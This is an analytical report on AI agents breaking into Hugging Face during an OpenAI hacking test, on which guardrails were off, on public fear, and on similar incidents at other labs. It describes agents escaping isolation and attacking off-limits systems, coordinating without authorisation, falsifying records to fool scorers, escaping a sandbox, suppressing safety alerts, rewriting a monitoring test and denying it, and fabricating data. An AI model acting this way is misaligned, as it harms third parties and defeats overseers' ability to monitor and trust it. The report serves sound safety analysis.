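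The worst kinds of unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI thinks agents picked up the habit in training where they were supposed to work together, then carried it over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. The message board let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others, so this communication may have mattered as much as the cheating. OpenAI had not meant to teach agents to do either. The rising rates are what we would expect if training caused the break-in, but they do not prove that it did.

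The design of the test made things worse. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents happened to coincide. That description makes the behavior sound a little more unusual than it was, because the agents had been leaving notes about unobtainable files since May.

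The research model was not the only one to cheat. Nolan reports that METR had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in tests so often that METR could not confidently measure the model's abilities.

Ó hÉigeartaigh said in July that there was no sign of the models trying to mislead their users. METR's findings mostly support this, but at least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small trials aimed at the automated scorer. The investigators saw little reasoning about deceiving people, although a few agents put innocent-looking labels on harmful uploads to Hugging Face. A habit of deceiving scorers is still worrying, because developers use automated scorers to train and test models.

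### Which guardrails were off

After testing several of the guardrails on its public products, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe".

| Guardrail | During the test | What OpenAI reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of hacking requests | Reduced on purpose | No separate result |
| Classifiers | Off on purpose | They would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers |
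| System prompt and control software from public products | Not in use; the models had a simpler prompt | With them, a model's tendency to attack off-limits systems could fall more than a hundredfold |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Not in use | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts tested |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Not running on this test | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in |
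| Isolation from the internet | On | Agents got past it |

The classifier result is weaker evidence than it looks. Solving ExploitGym tasks requires working attacks, so a classifier that flags dangerous hacking will also flag legitimate solutions. OpenAI could not have measured the models' abilities with the classifier on. METR thinks the classifier would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover investigating this.

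OpenAI had no such reason to do without the monitoring, because someone can watch a model hack its assigned target and step in only if it turns to something else. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in many of its training runs and of most of the coding agents its staff used, but had not done so in this test. It now requires such monitoring for all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

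However, an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also improved its monitor using what it had learned from the break-in, so the July monitor might have done less well.

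The hundredfold reduction is the best evidence for blaming the missing guardrails, because it concerns the models' behavior and not just the chance of detection. If a different system prompt and control program make such attacks rare, their absence explains a good deal. But the result is preliminary, and OpenAI does not name the model it tested. It may not have been the research model, which even OpenAI's own researchers could no longer access by late July. A hundredfold reduction might also not have been enough. If each agent had acted independently, it would have left about seven attackers out of 700, and in July a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

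The guardrails that OpenAI deliberately switched off, refusals and classifiers, were meant to stop the models from hacking at all, not to keep them to their assigned task. A human security tester who agrees to break into a client's network still leaves other companies' networks alone. The agents either lacked this restraint or had so little of it that a hard task and some encouragement from other agents overcame it. OpenAI's later test of Astra suggests that training can supply this restraint separately from those guardrails, since Astra left the planted off-limits targets alone even without its usual cyber safeguards.

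### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The more of OpenAI's safety training the research model had received, the more the break-in counts against that training. METR understands that the model was not a helpful-only model and that OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. But OpenAI removed some details from METR's report about how it had trained and used the model, to protect its intellectual property. It has not explained how it reduced the model's refusals, which kinds of safety training the model had, or whether it expected the model to follow the Model Spec's rules.

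If the research model had the same safety training as OpenAI's products, that training failed badly under pressure, and the products may share the weakness. If OpenAI had left some of it out, the break-in is weaker evidence about the products and mainly shows the risks of running half-finished models without monitoring them. Missing guardrails would then explain more of what happened, because they would include the omitted safety training. Reducing refusals may also have had side effects, because training a model to comply can make it misaligned in other ways.

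The tendency was not confined to an experimental model. GPT-5.6 Sol was a public model, though it was running without its classifiers and with other safeguards reduced. OpenAI found that one of its agents had run code on a Hugging Face server and that another had copied private data into a public dataset. On 19 July, agents running on a third model, an unreleased relative of Astra, used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

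It is harder to tell whether the research model was much more likely to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model accounted for 95% of the attacking agents, but the published reports do not give the number of agents OpenAI launched on each model. If OpenAI launched twenty times as many on the research model, the two were about equally likely to attack. The Sol agents also joined a message board that the research model's agents had created, so their conduct does not show what they would have done without those agents.

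CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

The most useful experiment would repeat the test with the same research model, reducing only its refusals and leaving the other guardrails on. If the agents kept to their targets, the missing guardrails would look like the main cause. Keeping the model locked away is a sensible precaution, but it prevents anyone from running this experiment.

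### Guardrails that hindered the defenders

Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' leading hosted models, which, unlike the attacking models, ran with classifiers. The work meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' guardrails blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

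The team turned to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own computers. The model helped them reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 recorded events, which Hugging Face says took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company's systems.

For this, Hugging Face needed only a model with looser guardrails than the hosted models had, not an uncensored one. Those looser guardrails also let GLM-5.2 help attackers, and its usefulness to Hugging Face does not reduce that danger. But it does show that strict guardrails can hinder defenders in an emergency.

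Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded more broadly that defenders need wide access to nearly the best models "within hours or even minutes" of an attack. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so its leaders were likely to favour this answer. Alternatively, companies can lift the guardrails for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for this after the attack. It also gave METR's investigators, whose analysis of the break-in had run into OpenAI's classifiers too, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those classifiers. Vetting works well for an investigation that starts two weeks later, but a company attacked at the weekend would need to have been approved beforehand.

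## How missing guardrails affect public fear

No one has reported any injuries from the break-in at Hugging Face. But Newport notes that the *Wall Street Journal* called it "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", and that the Associated Press mentioned the director of *The Terminator*. Psychologists have long studied why some dangers alarm people out of proportion to the number of victims.

Paul Slovic reviewed much of this work in *Perception of risk* (1987). Slovic and colleagues had asked experts, students and members of two civic groups to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people could control the risk. Dread and unfamiliarity predicted ordinary people's fears better than expected deaths did. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst on every undesirable characteristic. The researchers found the public's views consistent and reasonable, because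 people care not only about expected deaths but also about whether a technology could kill many at once or harm future generations.

Slovic studied how individuals judge a hazard. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines what happens as news of a hazard spreads. Scientists, officials, campaigners, journalists and friends all pass the news on, and each can make the danger seem larger or smaller by choosing what to repeat. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released radiation that was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter regulation worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. Smoking and indoor radon are well-documented dangers but aroused relatively little interest.

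Kasperson and colleagues called their theory a "fledgling conceptual framework". It is easier to apply after an event than to test, because it fits both growing alarm, which is called amplification, and fading alarm, which is called attenuation.

### A break-in feared more than its damage, and fakes feared less

The break-in had several features that Slovic's group associated with fear. The technology was unfamiliar, the agents chose their own target, and for days neither company knew what was happening.

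The AI industry also added to the alarm. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the break-in as the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and said the company had paused training. Soon afterwards, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create ways to pace AI development. People have more reason to take alarm seriously when it comes from the companies building the technology than when it comes from a columnist.

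The fear was large compared with the known damage, but not necessarily excessive. Astral Codex Ten criticises the idea that a mild first incident should reassure us, comparing it to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The comparison holds only if worse is coming, and the break-in alone doesn't show that. Still, frightened people may have been thinking about what a more capable model could do, and counting the servers this one entered doesn't address that worry.

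Sexual fakes made with altered image generators are more like radon, which harms people without frightening them much. The fakes have real victims, and "nudify" websites already had a large audience by 2023. But faked photographs are older than AI, each one usually harms one person, and someone clearly chose to make it. Governments took years to act against the tools.

Governments reacted much faster to Grok than to altered models. Three countries blocked it within three weeks of the first wave of sexualised pictures in January 2026. Grok was making such images on a far larger scale, and a government can block one company more easily than thousands of copied models. Grok also posted its pictures on a social network full of journalists and politicians, while the users of altered models mostly worked out of sight. Under the theory of amplification, we would expect a stronger reaction to the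 public images even if the numbers had been equal.

No poll has directly compared fear of rogue agents with fear of sexual fakes. The closest comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, which asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% were more concerned about people using AI, and 33% about autonomous agents. Fear of an uncontrollable machine may explain the headlines about the break-in better than it explains what most people fear.

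### Polls that repeat a question

Polls can measure a change in fear only if they ask the same question each time. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys and shows that wording has a large effect. When the Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 37% did, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm and offered no middle answer, 34% said more good. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones.

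*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the longest series in the table, from Pew. Only one of the other series has readings from both before and after the break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026.

| Pollster | Answer it counted | Earlier results | Latest result | Does the series span the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | "More concerned than excited" about AI in daily life | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 | 52% (3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026) | No |
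| Gallup and Bentley University | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% (3,270 adults, 4–11 May 2026) | No |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% (1,397 adults, 19–23 March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% in August 2026 | 39% (1,277 adults, 17–20 September 2026) | No, both followed it |

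The main rise in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and most of the events that drew wide attention to removed guardrails came later. The figure has hardly changed since, despite the "MechaHitler" posts, the first self-harm lawsuits and Grok's editing of photographs to undress people. However, the question can't measure growing fear among people who were already more concerned than excited. Pew also changed the wording slightly after 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it treats the results as one trend.

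Young adults have become more worried about AI, even though the overall average has stayed flat. The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 47% to 55% between 2025 and 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 52% to 47%. Jobs may be part of the reason, since someone starting a career has good reason to care more about them than about a chatbot's filters. McClain and Park found that 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

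Gallup (2026) found a sharper rise, but it was partly a return to the 2023 level. The timing of the news could also mislead readers, because Semafor reported the result in late July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but Gallup had finished its interviews two months before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Quinnipiac's series is the most useful for judging the effect of the break-in. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share expecting more harm than good had already risen by 11 points in the year to March 2026. In September, after two months of news about rogue agents, it was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as "little changed". If the break-in had greatly changed Americans' general view of AI, this question should have shown it. But the question concerns daily life, and a person could become much more afraid of AI hacking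 a bank without expecting it to cause more trouble in their own day-to-day life.

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) is more alarming than its figures justify. The share with a negative view rose three points from August to September, reaching its highest level since the question began in March. But the September poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's sample was similar in size, the margin on the difference is about four points, so the rise may be due to chance. Both polls also came after OpenAI's disclosure, so they provide no baseline from before it.

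YouGov polled Americans on 18–21 September and found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). A gap that wide, six weeks before the midterm elections, suggests that people's politics affect how they judge the risks. When Pew asked in June whether people were more concerned or excited about AI, the gap was much smaller, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned.

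Earlier in the year, YouGov (2026) had repeated some questions it first asked before the Grok images appeared. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, a share not significantly different from September 2025. The scandal over undressed photographs gave people no reason to change their minds about employment, and a poll can detect an incident's effect only if it asks about something the incident might change.

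### Comparisons between different questions

Polls by different organisations are a poor basis for identifying a trend. In May 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that a poll by AP and the research centre NORC put the figure at 64%. The difference is more probably due to the organisations' different methods than to Americans becoming calmer after the break-in.

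In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Government Technology cites an August 2025 poll in which 58% feared that AI "could risk the future of humankind". In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The last figure, 73%, does not show that concern rose, because Quinnipiac's March results on harm and good did not include a matching figure from before the break-in. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, and the 73% includes the 35% who were only "somewhat concerned". A person can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely.

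The word "guardrails" changes its meaning in polls. Quinnipiac University Poll reports that 91% of Americans think it important for the United States to "establish guardrails for AI systems". Respondents were probably thinking of laws, and could answer without knowing that a chatbot has refusals or that anyone can remove them. The result is good evidence of support for regulation, but it doesn't measure what people think about a company that switches a classifier off.

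### Why a change between two polls does not identify a cause

Even if a good poll had found a ten-point rise in fear between June and September 2026, it would not show that the break-in caused the rise. Reuters mentions several other reasons for concern in the same period, including jobs, data centres and an Anthropic researcher who left over fears for humanity's survival. Reuters also found that 69% of Americans had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development. Some of those calls may have been responses to the break-in, and some would have come anyway.

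If a poll does not change after an incident, that does not show the incident had no effect on public fear. The incident may have frightened some people while something else reassured others, or it may have changed the character of the fear without changing its size. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared a survey taken just before the 1986 accident with one taken just after it. After the accident, people dreaded nuclear power more and thought they knew more about its risks, but they rated the severity of those risks lower. A single question about overall concern could have missed these changes. The sample was small, so the exact pattern may not be reliable.

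Two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania are a good starting point for such a study. The centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the answers of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and of 1,320 adults to the same core questions between 16 June and 19 July. The second survey closed two days before OpenAI's announcement. A third survey soon afterwards would have measured the change over a short period, but it would not have separated the effect of the break-in from that of other news.

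Pollsters could also compare people who had heard of the break-in with people who had not. But people who follow AI news differ from other people in age, education and probably in how worried they already were. Randomly assigning what each person reads avoids this problem.

### Experiments with headlines

The largest experiment of this kind tested the common complaint that catastrophe stories distract people from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online studies with a total of 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and partly in Britain. Except for a control group, which saw no headlines, each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the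 style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one than the control group did, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, did not consistently fall. In one study they rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. It did not recur in the third and largest study. In every group of the third study, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

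This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. Readers who worry about rogue agents don't seem to worry less about sexual fakes. But the participants were paid volunteers who answered right after reading a few headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. The study also can't show how legislators or editors divide their time, which is limited in a way that worry may not be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

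*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis in which Grunewald found that policymakers and the public had not ignored current harms as interest in AI catastrophe grew. However, attention to both may have risen because attention to AI was rising generally. In that case, current harms could still have received less attention than they would have without the catastrophe stories.

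*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that concrete harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise more concern than talk of extinction. The researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for effective messages. Their result fits the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's study. It also suggests that ChatGPT's conversations with a suicidal teenager could worry people more than an attack on a company most had never heard of, even though the attack sounds more like science fiction.

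No published experiment seems to have directly tested how missing guardrails affect public fear. Such an experiment could give one group a story in which an AI acts by itself and another group the same story with a company switching off its safeguards, then compare how dangerous people think AI is, whom they blame and whether they want regulation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that how human-like descriptions contribute to fear still needs investigation.

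Such an experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could write four versions of a report on the break-in, varying whether the agents or OpenAI's staff are the subject of the main sentences and whether the reduced guardrails are mentioned. Varying the two separately matters because a journalist can call an AI "rogue" and still explain that its guardrails were off.

Theories of risk perception don't clearly predict whether missing guardrails make people more afraid. On Slovic's account, people should be less afraid of a danger that someone can control, so learning that OpenAI had switched the guardrails off might calm them, since someone can switch them back on. But Kasperson and colleagues point out that the reaction to an accident often depends on whether people think the responsible institutions are adequate and whether there is someone to blame. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans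 have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These people may be more frightened by a company that removes guardrails than by a machine that malfunctions.

### Headlines about the break-in

OpenAI mentioned the reduced guardrails in its announcement, so journalists could report this from the first day. Of seven headlines about the break-in, from AP, Axios, Scientific American, Willison, Nolan, Jackson and Ford, and one other publication, none mentions the guardrails in its main part. Two say the models went rogue or were "going rogue", one calls the event "science fiction that happened" and another refers to "escaping models". Axios' headline, about missed warning signs, points most clearly to a human failure. Seven headlines are not a representative sample, and a proper count would need hundreds.

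News articles can be more balanced than their headlines. The Philadelphia Inquirer printed an AP story whose headline said OpenAI had blamed the event on its models "going rogue". The story explained in its fourth paragraph that the system had reduced guardrails because it was supposed to be in an isolated test environment. Soon afterwards, it covered experts who thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology, and then one who stressed how independently the models had acted. Someone who saw only the headline would not have learned that the guardrails had been reduced.

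Later stories may also omit the detail. In its September poll story, Reuters described the break-in in one sentence, saying that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, without mentioning guardrails. A story about a poll has little room for background, and one example doesn't establish a pattern. But the omission fits the filtering that Kasperson and colleagues describe, in which each person who passes on a story keeps the most striking part.

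Companies also filter what the public hears. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, shared posts crediting the Chinese model his company had used with a "heroic stand". Astral Codex Ten points out that the model only helped to reconstruct the attack after it had succeeded. The story suited Hugging Face, which would suffer if the public associated open models with hacking.

### "Rogue AI" and "the guardrails were off"

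Hannes Cools and others complained after the break-in that talk of a "rogue" AI shielded OpenAI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues more generally that organisations may exaggerate an AI system's independence and so hide the human decisions behind it. If a newspaper writes that "the AI escaped", readers have no particular reason to ask who built the system meant to contain it.

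The polls give little sign that the public has excused the companies. In September, after two months of stories about rogue agents, 73% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The figure might have been even higher if journalists had written more about OpenAI's decisions, and an experiment could test this.

Saying that a machine acted on its own need not excuse anyone. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told AP that the system "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". But he also compared the test to telling a student to do bad things, locking the door and leaving for the weekend, which would reflect badly on the teacher.

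The opposite phrase, "the guardrails were off", can also mislead. Newport, who blames OpenAI's carelessness, told readers outside cybersecurity that "there's not much to personally worry about here". One reader replied that nobody can dismiss an attack of this standard as sloppiness, because a highly capable system pursuing a narrow goal can do great damage without malice. The reader has a point, because carelessness explains why OpenAI failed to stop the agents, but people deciding how much to worry also need to know how often companies will be careless.

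Saying that a model's guardrails were removed is least reassuring about open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove them. It also leaves out which guardrails were missing. Most readers would probably imagine a single safety switch and conclude that the products they use could never behave like the model without guardrails, because their switch is on.

The same words can also frighten people unnecessarily. The *Wall Street Journal* essay about the "monster" inside ChatGPT encouraged readers to think that a model without safety training shows what it is really like. After the break-in, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, warned that people worried about misalignment risked "overclaiming" and looking foolish later. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case their behaviour could not show that such training fails. OpenAI has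 still not disclosed enough to settle whether his suspicion was right.

How the public reacts to the phrase "reduced guardrails" could affect what companies test and report. Beth Barnes of METR praised OpenAI for testing models that rarely refuse requests, because the public benefits from such tests while the company that runs them takes on the trouble and risk. OpenAI could have skipped the test and reported that its model had no worrying hacking abilities. If every mention of reduced guardrails causes a scandal, other companies will have a reason to skip such tests and report that their models are not worrying.

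## Do removed guardrails explain the harm better than the systems do?

Whether the phrase "reduced guardrails" should cause a scandal depends on how much of the harm the missing guardrails explain. The seven cases differ too much for a single answer, but we can apply the same three tests to each.

### Three tests

The guardrails-on test is whether the harm would still have happened if the same model had been in the same situation with its guardrails in place. Courts reason in much the same way when they ask whether an injury would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act. If the harm would not have happened, removing the guardrails was a necessary cause, though not necessarily the only one.

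The weaker-model test is to imagine removing the same guardrails from a less capable model. If little harm follows, the harm depended on the stronger model's abilities, but if the same harm follows, it did not. A model can be weaker in just one respect, like an image generator that draws landscapes well but never learned to draw nudes.

In the similar-conduct test, we look for the same kind of behaviour in models whose guardrails were on. If we find it, the harm can occur without removal, and the cause may be a tendency of the model or a fault in the guardrails. The test is easy to misapply because a case counts only if the guardrails that could have prevented the harm were on. For example, a hacking exercise in which the model keeps its safety training but runs without classifiers doesn't qualify.

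### A worked example

These tests cannot divide the blame between removed guardrails and the systems themselves, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a task that the agent could finish by breaking into another firm. The agent attempts the break-in 50% of the time without guardrails and 1% of the time with them. A strong model succeeds in 40% of its attempts and a weak one in 2%. The chance of harm is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds.

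| | Guardrails on (attempts 1% of the time) | Guardrails off (attempts 50% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model (2% of attempts succeed) | 0.02% | 1% |
| Strong model (40% of attempts succeed) | 0.4% | 20% |

Without guardrails, the strong model's harm rate is 20%. Restoring the guardrails cuts it to 0.4%, and switching to the weak model, also without guardrails, cuts it to 1%. Either the missing guardrails or the model's ability can therefore look like the cause, depending on the comparison.

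Harm rises by 19.98 percentage points from the safest combination, a weak model with guardrails, to the most dangerous, a strong model without them. If we count removal first, it raises the weak model's harm from 0.02% to 1%, or 0.98 points, and the switch to a strong model adds the other 19. If we count the strong model first, it adds only 0.38 points, and removal then adds 19.6. Removal therefore accounts for either 5% or 98% of the increase, depending on the order.

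Neither order is more correct than the other. Removal multiplies the harm by 50 and the stronger model multiplies it by 20, so together they multiply it by 1,000. Of the 19.98 points, 18.62 appear only when both causes are present. Averaging the two orders gives removal 10.29 points and ability 9.69, but this is a convention for dividing the total and doesn't reveal a true split.

Comparing the multipliers doesn't settle the matter either. Fifty is more than twenty, but the twenty depends on which weak model we chose. If that model had succeeded in only 0.4% of its attempts, the strong model would have multiplied the harm by 100.

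The example also shows that a very good guardrail can leave a serious problem. If the company ran 1,000 such tasks with the strong, guarded model and the results were independent, the chance of at least one successful break-in would be about 98%. With the weak, guarded model, it would be about 18%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July test.

The closest real figure is OpenAI's preliminary finding that the instructions and control software from its products could make attacks more than a hundred times rarer. This figure covers only how often attacks are attempted, and OpenAI has not published a comparable one for a weaker model.

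The example oversimplifies in one important way by assuming that guardrails restrain strong and weak models equally well. If the strong model got around them and attempted the break-in 10% of the time, the rate of harm with guardrails on would be 4%, ten times higher.

### Misconduct with the guardrails on

OpenAI has seen a stronger model get past a guardrail that had stopped earlier ones. In 2026 it let some staff use an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of the model based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to report its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the contest's rules called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox,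 a step on which earlier models had given up, and posted the results to GitHub.

The incident was minor, but it is the closest recorded case to a comparison of weaker and stronger models behind the same guardrail. Nobody had switched off the sandbox, but it failed to contain this model after containing the earlier ones, so how well it worked depended on the model inside it.

OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some earlier misconduct, the new safeguards caught considerably more of it and missed only minor cases. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. Better guardrails therefore helped, even though the tendency came from the model. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, one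 day before it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test without such monitoring.

Two cases from October 2026 are more troubling because the agents weakened the guardrails themselves. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI dated one to 3 October and discovered the other on 6 October. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work, according to *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026).

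One of the agents, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, had to build test tasks from feedback employees had left on Slack. A researcher had told it not to post anything there while it searched. When the safety monitor stalled, the agent first concluded that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and ordered the second to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert.

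The other agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, was copying part of one program's design into another. It had an instruction never to disable the monitor, but it passed a looser version of that instruction to a second agent. Both agents treated the looser version as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required there to be none. When the user asked the Astra agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

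No person had removed a guardrail in either case. The monitor was on, and OpenAI already required a second model to review the actions of Codex, its coding agent, in all internal use. OpenAI expected that reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures, but neither run stopped automatically. The company has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring.

The rules also had a gap. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) explains that OpenAI did not require this monitoring in tests of weaker models, such as GPT-6 Luna, and that a more capable agent could misuse the exemption. Putting fewer guardrails on a less capable model is sensible, but the policy fails if a strong model can get itself treated as a weak one.

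The October cases are good evidence that agents sometimes weaken oversight even when nobody has loosened a guardrail. They are weaker evidence about break-ins, because neither agent was attacking anything and neither case led to reported damage. OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents persisted too much in trying to finish their tasks, which it calls "benign" over-persistence, or tended to avoid monitoring in particular.

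OpenAI has not said how often this happens. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests training can reduce the tendency, but the October case shows training has not eliminated it.

The company's other disclosures are harder to use. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports from a voluntary scheme that began in September. In one, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used exposed credentials without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up. But at least two of the six incidents happened during training, when a model is unfinished, and OpenAI acknowledges that its research runs often lack the safeguards its products have.

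One training run from May is still informative because its task had nothing to do with hacking. An agent filling in a spreadsheet could not open some links it needed, so it tried to break into the system that supplied its software to reach the internet. A model evidently doesn't need a hacking assignment to behave this way, but the incident doesn't show what a finished product with all its guardrails would do.

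### Break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

The break-ins that other companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 look like more cases of misconduct with the guardrails on, since none of those companies said its models had been stripped of guardrails like an uncensored chatbot. But important guardrails were off for Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during hacking exercises. The company later found a fourth incident. In each exercise, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. According to Anthropic, the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in its public products, as is normal in such tests.

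Anthropic first called the incidents "closer to operational failures", because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had acted recklessly.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. Researchers replayed the session from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistaken belief that the internet was not real had fully explained its behaviour, the stronger signs should have changed that behaviour more.

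The missing guardrails mattered too. Anthropic's tests indicate that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and the company believes proper isolation would have prevented them all. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, the same tendency it is meant to catch.

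Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts from tests and training found no other incident as serious as the four. But the search first looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed misconduct that stayed inside a sandbox.

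In a separate case, Britain's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain the series of unauthorised actions the model took online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the model's cyber safeguards were off.

Meta and Google have disclosed much less. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company, accidentally gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) describes another Irregular test, in May, in which Google's Gemini models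 got into three companies' servers, reportedly without retrieving any information.

These reports do not establish which guardrails the Meta and Google models had. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester warned about the risks of using unreleased models internally, "particularly when safeguards are reduced" (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). But the senator was discussing several companies' incidents together, so the letter is not evidence that Meta had reduced its safeguards.

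| Incident | Guardrails on | Guardrails off or not working | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
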